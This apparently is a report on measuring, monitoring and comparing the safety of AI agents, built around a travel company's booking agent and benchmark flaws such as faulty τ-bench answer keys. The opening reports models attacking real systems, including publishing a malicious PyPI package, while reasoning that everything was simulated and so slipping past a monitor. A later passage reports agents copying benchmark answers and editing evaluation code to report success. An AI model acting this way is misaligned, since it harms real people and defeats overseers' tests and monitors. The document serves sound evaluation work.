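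Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target and attacked the company. Mythos 5 wrote throughout its attack that its surroundings were simulated. It registered an account on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software, and uploaded a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

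In July 2026 Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had apparently believed it was in a simulation. By September Anthropic had revised this view. Its researchers replayed Mythos 5's run with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 shown the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had been interpreting the evidence in whatever way let it continue the task.

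Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted limits. Anthropic has since built one, in which Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These percentages are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the automated tester was trying to provoke harm and nobody knows how often real users create such conditions.

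The models were also right that the exercise was simulated, which makes the improvement hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of training or because they recognise tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, advise testers not to ignore harm when the model thought nobody real would suffer. They reran versions of UK AISI's hacking exercise in simulation, and Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

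Before each batch of tests, an engineer at the travel company should try to reach the live booking system from inside the test environment, because a test cancellation that gets through will strand a real passenger. The tests should also include some requests with no permitted solution, such as a customer insisting on a refund that the rules forbid, because an agent that behaves well when there is an allowed way to help may act differently when there is none.

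### Why an average does not cover an attacker

A failure rate weights each request by how often ordinary customers make it, but an attacker looks for the requests that fail. Suppose one wording always makes the travel agent refund a ticket to the wrong person, and one customer in 100,000 happens to use it. The agent meets its limit of 1 in 100,000. If a fraudster posts the wording online and 5,000 people try it, the company has 5,000 harmful events.

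Running more ordinary tests can't rule this out. They might show that customers use the wording less than once in ten million requests, but it would still work every time for someone who knew it. Extrapolating to the riskiest of a million ordinary requests doesn't help either, since an attacker may write something that no ordinary customer would. Replayed conversations contain some attacks, but the attackers were trying to fool the previous model.

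Companies should hire people to attack the agent. If ten testers each spend 40 hours trying to get an unauthorised refund and fail, that is evidence about attackers with similar skill, time and tools. The company should report the testers' skill, time and tools alongside the result, and not convert it into a failure rate. Real attackers may have months, share what they learn and build on partial successes.

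Protection that doesn't depend on the request, such as the guard program, is more useful here. The company can also limit how much money a successful trick can take. If the server stops automatic refunds once they total $20,000 in a day and holds the rest for staff to review, even an attacker with a perfect trick can't take more than $20,000 a day. This cap works no matter how often attacks succeed, but it lets an attacker block honest customers' refunds by using it up.

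### Watching the bound after release

Failure rates can change even when the model stays the same. In OpenAI's data, the typical variation in a behaviour's rate while one model was in service was larger than the typical change between successive models, although updates to the standing instructions may explain part of this. A bound on the failure rate therefore needs checking for as long as the agent is in use.

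Large errors are safest to discover early, so the company could start with 10,000 real tasks and have staff check every irreversible transaction. If the true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, 100 times the claimed limit, these tasks would contain about ten harmful events, and the chance of seeing none would be less than 1 in 10,000. The Institute for Security and Technology argues for shifting emphasis from pre-release tests towards this kind of staged deployment, along with live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

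After that, the company handles about 83,000 tasks a month. At a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000, it would see at least one harmful event in slightly more than half of months. It could set an alarm for four or more events in a month, which would go off in about 1% of months at that rate. If the failure rate rose to five times the limit, the alarm would have a 60% chance of going off in the first month and an 84% chance within two. But if the rate only doubled, the alarm would take about 11 months to go off, on average.

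Blocked attempts give a faster signal. If the agent attempts an unauthorised transaction in 1 in 1,000 tasks and a check stops 99% of the attempts, the company will see about 19 blocked attempts a week. If that number doubled to 38, the company would notice within a week or two, long before it noticed the extra harm. The company still has to test the check separately, with planted attempts, because a week with few blocked attempts could mean that the agent is safer or that the check is broken.

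Monitoring should rely on records that the agent can't influence. When Anthropic tested one of its own monitors on the PyPI incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated, but about 50% once that reasoning was removed. The travel company can compare each irreversible transaction with the log of customers' button presses, whatever the agent wrote about consent. The company should not wait for complaints, since some customers won't notice a wrong cancellation until they reach the airport.

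In time, data from real use can replace test results as the main evidence. If the first million tasks contain at most four harmful events, the Clopper–Pearson bound from those tasks alone is below 1 in 100,000. Because the tasks are real, this bound isn't distorted by simulated customers or by the agent suspecting a test. Applying it to the following year still assumes that the customers, tools and agent stay much the same.

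### Changes that void the bound

Different changes void different parts of the company's evidence:

| Change | What no longer holds | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| New or updated model | All failure rates that depend on the agent's choices | The proof about the guard program |
| New tool | The assumption that the guard covers every route to the booking system | Tests of the guard on the old routes |
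| Existing tool works differently | The list of irreversible transactions | Results for tools that did not change |
| New language or group of customers | Any claim about the new customers | The bound for existing customers, if they get the same service |
| New judge | Comparisons with earlier rates | The recorded runs, which the new judge can score again |
| Discovery that the tests were flawed | Every bound that relied on the flawed tests, from the day the company published it | Evidence from real use |

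A model update can make an old bound wrong even when most behaviours barely change, though that stability may make it tempting to skip retesting. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, nine of OpenAI's 20 rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5, but the rate of lying about tools more than tripled. A travel company that kept its old bound after such an update could have had an agent inventing cancellation fees three times as often as before. Replaying a few hundred thousand old conversations would probably have revealed the problem, since OpenAI's simulation predicted the rise in lying about tools almost exactly.

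## Building a benchmark on which agents can be compared

So far the travel company has measured only its own agent. Suppose two suppliers now each offer it an agent, and each reports a low failure rate from its own tests. The company can't compare the two rates unless both suppliers counted the same events on the same kinds of task. Most existing safety benchmarks would not solve this problem.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 81% tested only for known risks, such as toxic text or a fixed list of tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. Only two looked for risks that nobody had foreseen. In 79%, the main or only result was a pass-fail proportion, which counts a minor failure, such as booking the wrong seat, the same as a serious one, such as cancelling a whole trip. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished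 levels of severity, and only 14 of those justified their levels, for example by citing an industry standard. About two-thirds used single exchanges, which can't reveal harm that builds up over an agent's run. The researchers treat the exact counts as indicative because people had to classify each benchmark by hand.

Two suppliers who report the same metric may mean different things by it. Solanke (2026), in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, catalogued 195 safety benchmarks and found that some use the same metric name for different measurements. In one benchmark, the "safety score" tests whether a system withholds forbidden information, while in another it is a weighted mark for medical safety. A high refusal rate is good if the requests are harmful but bad if they are harmless. Solanke didn't count how many names are used inconsistently, so the catalogue doesn't show how common the problem is.

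For example, the papers discussed in earlier sections define "compliance" differently. Bhardwaj uses it for the average share of rules obeyed, while Rabanser and colleagues use it for the share of runs with no violations. An agent that broke one of 20 rules in every run would score 95% by the first definition and zero by the second.

### When a safety benchmark measures ability

A benchmark labelled "safety" can also mostly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested for this by combining 12 benchmarks of general ability into one score for each of 26 chat models, then calculating the correlation between the models' ranking by that score and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

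| Safety benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MACHIAVELLI | It behaves less harmfully in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For comparison, the ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. A developer could therefore raise its ETHICS score just by training a bigger model and present the gain as progress on safety. The researchers call this *safetywashing* and recommend reporting every new safety benchmark's correlation with ability.

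The models in that study are now very old, but Princeton's results for agents on τ-bench's airline tasks allow a rough check on newer ones. Across 13 agents, the rank correlation between completing tasks and breaking no rules is about 0.89. Part of this correlation comes from how the two are measured, because both measures use the same runs and a wrong refund can count as both a failed task and a violation. The Brier score, which Rabanser and colleagues use for predictability, has a correlation of 0.95 with completion, almost the same as Ren and colleagues found between the Brier score and accuracy.

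A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. The travel company wants an agent that breaks few rules, whether that comes from safety training or general competence. The correlation matters to someone who funds safety research and wants to know whether that research achieved anything that using a bigger model would not have.

### The same events, severity scale and software

A fair comparison needs a written definition of the harmful event and a shared severity scale. Hong and colleagues found that most agent benchmarks lack such a definition. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) examined the records of airline runs and found an agent that refunded $200 for a delay when its instructions allowed $100. Another agent charged $2,010 to a customer with a budget of $1,000, and used the wrong payment method. Pass-or-fail scoring counts these failures equally, while scoring by dollars over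 the limit rates the second about ten times as severe.

When severity is measured in money, a published figure has to state which average it uses. Yu and colleagues, for example, estimate what copyright violations might cost a chatbot's operator if users send it 10,000 queries a day. They multiply a benchmark failure rate by the share of relevant requests, the chance of a lawsuit, the number of queries and the size of an award, and arrive at roughly $10,000 a year. For the award they use $31,591, the midpoint of past awards on a logarithmic scale. That is a typical award, but a few very large ones make the mean much higher. If awards follow a bell curve on that scale, the mean is about 13 times the midpoint, and the expected cost is well over $100,000 a year. Yu and colleagues intended their estimate only as an order-of-magnitude illustration.

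The software around the model matters as much as the scoring. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites a cybersecurity test on which researchers improved an agent's performance by 10% just by installing missing Python packages. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu et al., 2025) added software that reminds an agent of its rules, trims old conversation and asks the customer to confirm before the agent changes anything. This raised one Qwen3 model's completion rate on corrected airline tasks from 58.5% to 78.2%. If one supplier used such software and the other didn't, a 20-point gap between their agents would not show which model was better.

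To compare models, a tester should give them identical tools and software. However, some developers train their models to work with their own software, and those models may do worse with other software. A travel company buying a complete product should also compare the products as sold, giving each the same tools and permissions in the same simulated booking system.

### Weighting tasks by how often they occur

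A benchmark's average depends on its mix of tasks. Kirgis and colleagues took 13 airline tasks in which the simulated customer presses for an exception to the rules, and counted how often each agent gave in. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo completed tasks about equally reliably, but GPT-4 Turbo was roughly four times as likely to give in. Whether that difference matters to a company depends on how many of its customers press for exceptions.

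Suppose agent A breaks a rule in 0.1% of ordinary tasks and 8% of tasks with a pushy customer, while agent B does so in 0.5% and 2%. The rate in use is

failure rate in use = sum over all kinds of task of (share of that kind in use × failure rate on that kind)

| Share of pushy customers | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (the benchmark) | 4.05% | 1.25% |
| 10% | 0.89% | 0.65% |
| 2% | 0.26% | 0.53% |

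On the benchmark, B looks three times as safe as A. For a company where only 2% of customers are pushy, A is twice as safe as B. The ranking reverses when about 6% of customers are pushy. A benchmark should therefore state its mix of tasks and publish a failure rate for each kind, so that every company can weight the rates by its own mix.

Yu and colleagues propose a similar calculation for chatbots. They multiply the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by the *prevalence* of such requests, meaning how often real users make them. Their example combines Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates on the AIR 2024 benchmark with prevalences from the WildChat conversations. Two of the four results in their main table don't follow from its inputs. This table converts them to requests per 100,000:

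| Category | Requests made | Refusal rate as printed | Unrefused requests as printed | Recalculated from printed inputs | Recalculated with the appendix's refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 50 | 97.8% | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Hate or toxicity | 140 | 95.1% | 7 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Violence or extremism | 790 | 80.6% | 1,150 | 153 | 120 |
| Sexual content | 5,930 | 84.8% | 120 | 901 | 1,150 |

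The paper's appendix lists the refusal rates for violence and sexual content the other way round from the main table. Recalculating with the appendix's rates gives the same two results as the main table, but in swapped rows. The main table has therefore almost certainly swapped the two categories' refusal rates and results, but not their prevalences. This affects the paper's own example, which compares hate with violence. The printed figures differ by a factor of about 160, when they should differ by a factor of about 17. The general point still holds, because refusal rates between 81% and 98% still lead to exposures that differ by a factor of 1,000.

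These figures estimate exposure rather than harm. AIR 2024 marks ambiguous answers separately, so some of the "unrefused" requests got an answer that was neither a refusal nor clearly harmful. Real requests may also be easier or harder to refuse than the benchmark's. Weighting by prevalence means rare disasters have almost no effect on the average, so the travel company needs its separate limit on severe events.

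Weighting a score by a product's popularity gives an estimate of total harm across users rather than the risk to an individual user. In a trial benchmark about teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol's potential harm in conversations about suicide attempts was about 14 times that of Claude Sonnet 5, although both models gave inadequate responses 12.5% of the time. Most of the gap comes from the assumption that ChatGPT reaches 59% of the relevant users and Claude 3%. A public health agency might want to know the total, but it would mislead a parent choosing between the two.

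### How many runs a comparison takes

Suppose the travel company wants to tell an agent that breaks a rule in 1% of tasks from one that does so in 2%. It accepts a 5% chance of declaring a difference where none exists (the *significance level*) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference that does exist (the *power*). If p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates, the number of independent runs needed for each agent is approximately

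n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.85 is (1.960 + 0.842)², from the points on the bell curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. Here

n = 7.85 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.01² ≈ 2,300

Agent benchmarks are usually far smaller. Running τ-bench's 26 sound airline tasks five times each would give at most 130 independent runs per agent. With that many runs, a tester could reliably distinguish a 6% violation rate only from a rate of about 17% or more. Distinguishing a rate of 1 in 100,000 from 2 in 100,000 would take about 2.4 million runs per agent. A common benchmark can therefore rank agents by fairly frequent violations, but not by the unauthorised transactions that worry the travel company most.

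Repeated runs of the same task count for less than new tasks. If each task gets K runs and the outcomes within a task have a correlation of ρ, the total number of runs has to grow by a factor of

1 + (K − 1) × ρ

With five runs per task and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 3, so the company would need about 6,900 runs, five on each of 1,380 tasks, instead of one run on each of 2,300 tasks. To measure consistency as well, the company could run most tasks once and a few hundred several times.

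*Pairing* means giving both agents the same tasks and comparing them task by task. Tasks that both agents handle properly, or that both get wrong, then drop out of the comparison. Pairing helps when the same tasks are difficult for both agents:

| Share of A's failures that B also has | Only A fails | Only B fails | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (coincidence only) | 0.98% | 1.98% | 2,300 |
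| 80% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 1,100 |
| 100% | 0% | 1% | 780 |

If the overlap is pure coincidence, pairing neither helps nor hurts. The simulated customer must follow the same instructions with both agents, although its messages will differ once the agents reply differently.

A benchmark should publish an interval for the difference between agents as well as for each agent's rate, because two agents' intervals can overlap even when the data show a real difference. If two agents have observed rates of 1% and 2% over 1,600 runs each, their separate 95% intervals run from about 0.5% to 1.5% and from 1.3% to 2.7%. These overlap, but the interval for the difference runs from 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points and excludes zero.

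Leaderboards compare many agents at once, which produces false differences. Thirteen agents form 78 pairs, so if all 13 were equally safe, about four pairs would still appear to differ at the 5% level. Keeping the chance of even one false difference below 5% requires a stricter threshold, which raises the number of runs needed per agent from 2,300 to about 5,300. A leaderboard with fewer runs should group agents whose results don't differ significantly instead of ranking them individually.

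### Checking the judge and the answer key

A judge's errors distort a comparison more when they favour one agent. Suppose the judge catches 90% of A's violations but only 60% of B's, perhaps because B explains its mistakes more persuasively. True violation rates of 1% and 2% then appear as 0.9% and 1.2%, and telling those apart takes about 18,000 runs per agent. People should therefore check the judge on runs from every agent, without knowing which agent produced them.

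τ-bench's airline tasks show how far wrong an answer key can be. In one task, the customer's flight is delayed, but she doesn't want to change or cancel it. The airline's policy allows compensation only after a change or cancellation, yet the key expects the agent to send her a $150 certificate. An agent that follows the policy fails this task, and one that breaks it passes.

Rabanser and colleagues report that Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Kirgis and colleagues audited the tasks before learning of those findings and identified 25 as faulty, including 20 of the same 24. Of the 25, nine had an answer key that contradicted the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database, tools or grading. In five of the nine with contradictions, the key required a cancellation that the policy forbade. Tuning an agent to score well on those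 five tasks would teach it to make forbidden cancellations, which is roughly what the travel company fears.

Correcting the tasks changed the ranking of the three models that Cuadron and colleagues tested:

| Model | Completed, original tasks | Completed, corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |

After researchers corrected the benchmark's answers and clarified its customer instructions, GPT-5 went from last to first, though some of the improvement may come from the clearer instructions. Kirgis and colleagues instead removed the faulty tasks, and the average share of tasks that an agent solved five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. On Princeton's page for all 50 tasks, no listed agent completes more than 59%, while the best agent on the page for the 26 sound tasks completes 83%.

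People had used τ-bench widely for more than a year before these audits, although its results showed signs of the faulty tasks. Kirgis and colleagues began with tasks that agents solved less than 5% of the time and tasks on which more capable agents failed more often. They then had two language models look for faulty tasks. GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 but also flagged 12 sound tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24 but also flagged nine sound ones. Models are therefore useful for listing tasks that may be faulty, but people have to decide which ones are. Even the two human audits disagreed about nine of the 50 tasks.

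Comparing low failure rates requires a much more accurate answer key. If errors in the key add false violations in 1% of tasks for both agents, true failure rates of 1% and 2% appear as about 2% and 3%. The safer agent no longer looks twice as safe as the other, and the comparison needs 3,800 runs per agent instead of 2,300.

Developers can find many of a benchmark's errors before releasing it. For *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), reviewers read all 580 tasks and found that 101 needed correcting. A person also used the agent's tools to complete selected tasks that every model had failed, showing that those tasks were possible.

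Scoring an agent that does nothing is also useful. According to *Veritas* (2026), the reference solution makes no change to the database in 24 airline tasks of τ²-bench, τ-bench's successor. The automatic check therefore can't distinguish a correct run from an idle one in these tasks, which are not the same 24 as the faulty ones. A benchmark that measures only harm has this problem on every task, since an agent that refuses every request will never cancel the wrong flight. Solanke describes a solution from NESSiE, a benchmark about keeping information confidential. NESSiE pairs each task in which the model must withhold information with one in which it must provide it, and gives credit only if the model gets both right. The travel company could pair a refund that its rules forbid with a nearly identical one that they allow.

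### Hidden tasks and an outside tester

Once tasks are public, an agent may look up the answers. Kirgis and colleagues describe web-browsing agents that noticed they had found a benchmark's dataset online and copied from it. They also cite a report by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, in which agents found the exact answers to hacking challenges in online write-ups. Other agents exploited bugs in the scoring or changed the evaluation code to report success. Even without internet access, a model may have seen the tasks during training and behave well only on those.

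Hiding the tasks makes this much harder, but it also hides any mistakes in them. Two teams could audit τ-bench because its tasks and answers were public. A reasonable compromise is to publish a sample, let outside auditors see the whole set under an agreement, and release old tasks when new ones replace them. Testers should also read the records of runs for signs of copying or, as the previous section explained, signs that the model suspected it was being tested.

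Benchmark tasks need regular replacement, and someone has to be responsible for it. Solanke classed the code repositories of 137 of the 195 benchmarks as stale. According to Future AGI's *tau bench explained*, τ-bench's original repository now carries a warning that its tasks are out of date and a pointer to the successor. The successor still contained the airline and retail errors when Cuadron and colleagues checked in 2025. Rabanser and colleagues recommend replacing fixed task lists with benchmarks that generate new variations, for instance by renaming data fields or making tools fail.

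New tasks may be harder or easier than the old ones, so results from the two sets can't be compared directly. The tester can measure the difference by running a few old agents on both sets. If an unchanged agent breaks rules in 2% of the old tasks and 3% of the new ones, a new agent that breaks rules in 2.5% of the new tasks may well be safer than one that did so in 2% of the old tasks.

The suppliers shouldn't run the tests themselves. Suppose a supplier tests ten versions of an agent on 2,300 tasks and submits the best result. If every version has a true failure rate of 2%, the supplier will report about 1.55% on average, without falsifying anything. An outside tester can limit each supplier to one attempt and fix the number of runs in advance. Kirgis and colleagues also want developers to release the records of their runs, with restricted access where privacy or trade secrets require it,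 because the public currently has to take benchmark results on trust.

### Can one standard serve different uses?

A travel agent, a coding agent and a medical assistant can cause different kinds of harm, so a single list of tasks and a single safety score would suit none of them. Yu and colleagues argue that safety is not one quantity, and that many harms depend on who is speaking and in what setting. People also disagree about how severe a harm is. In one study that Yu and colleagues cite, men rated the same responses as less toxic than women did. Using the majority rating hides this disagreement and may underestimate the harm to those most exposed to it.

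Kirgis and colleagues think the companies deploying agents know best which risks matter in their business. It is sensible to let these companies choose what to test, but a company that also sets its own pass mark has the conflict of interest described earlier.

Benchmarks can share methods even if their tasks differ. Each could state its events and exposure, calculate intervals in the same way, check its judge and answer key, and publish counts for each kind of task and level of severity. An airline and a bank could then apply their own weights to the same results. Solanke proposes a standard register in which each benchmark defines its metrics, names its judge and explains any departure from the usual meaning. Such a register would have prevented the confusion over "compliance", though it wouldn't make different measurements comparable.

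General-purpose agents are harder to compare, because their users may ask for almost anything and no declared mix of tasks will reflect actual use for long. Separate benchmarks for particular jobs are more realistic for these agents than one overall ranking.

### A form for reporting a result

Yu and colleagues offer a checklist of 37 items for designing a safety benchmark. They tried it on AIR 2024, which fully met seven of the items. The shorter form below is for reporting a comparison between two agents. It is filled in with invented results for the travel company's suppliers.

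| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Agents | Products A and B as sold, with model version, prompt, settings and test dates; same tools and permissions |
| Harmful event | The agent breaks at least one of the company's 20 written rules |
| Severity scale | Loss to the customer: low (under $50), medium ($50 to $1,000), high (over $1,000) |
| Exposure | 2,300 tasks, one run of each task per agent |
| Mix of tasks | A random sample of last quarter's requests; in 100 of them the customer presses for an exception |
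| Outside the test | Deliberate fraud, languages other than English, and harm too rare to appear in 2,300 runs |
| Violations | A: 23 (15 low, 6 medium, 2 high). B: 46 (38 low, 7 medium, 1 high) |
| Rates with 95% intervals | A: 1.0% (0.6% to 1.5%). B: 2.0% (1.5% to 2.7%) |
| Paired comparison | Both failed 18 tasks, only A failed 5, only B failed 28; difference 1.0 points (0.5 to 1.5) |
| Results by kind of task | Ordinary: A 14 of 2,200, B 40 of 2,200. Pushy customers: A 9 of 100, B 6 of 100 |
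| Usefulness | A completed 81% of tasks and B 84% |
| Judge | A language model flags runs and people check every flag. People also read 500 unflagged runs per agent and found no violation, so up to 0.6% of unflagged runs may contain one |
| Answer key | Two people checked each task separately, corrected 310 tasks and removed 40 before testing |
| Secrecy and test recognition | Neither supplier had seen the tasks; A mentioned a possible test in 12% of runs and B in 30% |
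| Tester | An outside laboratory, paid by the travel company; one attempt per supplier, with the number of runs fixed in advance |
| Records | Auditors can read every run on request |
| Expiry | 30 June 2027, or earlier for an agent whose model, prompt, software or tools change |
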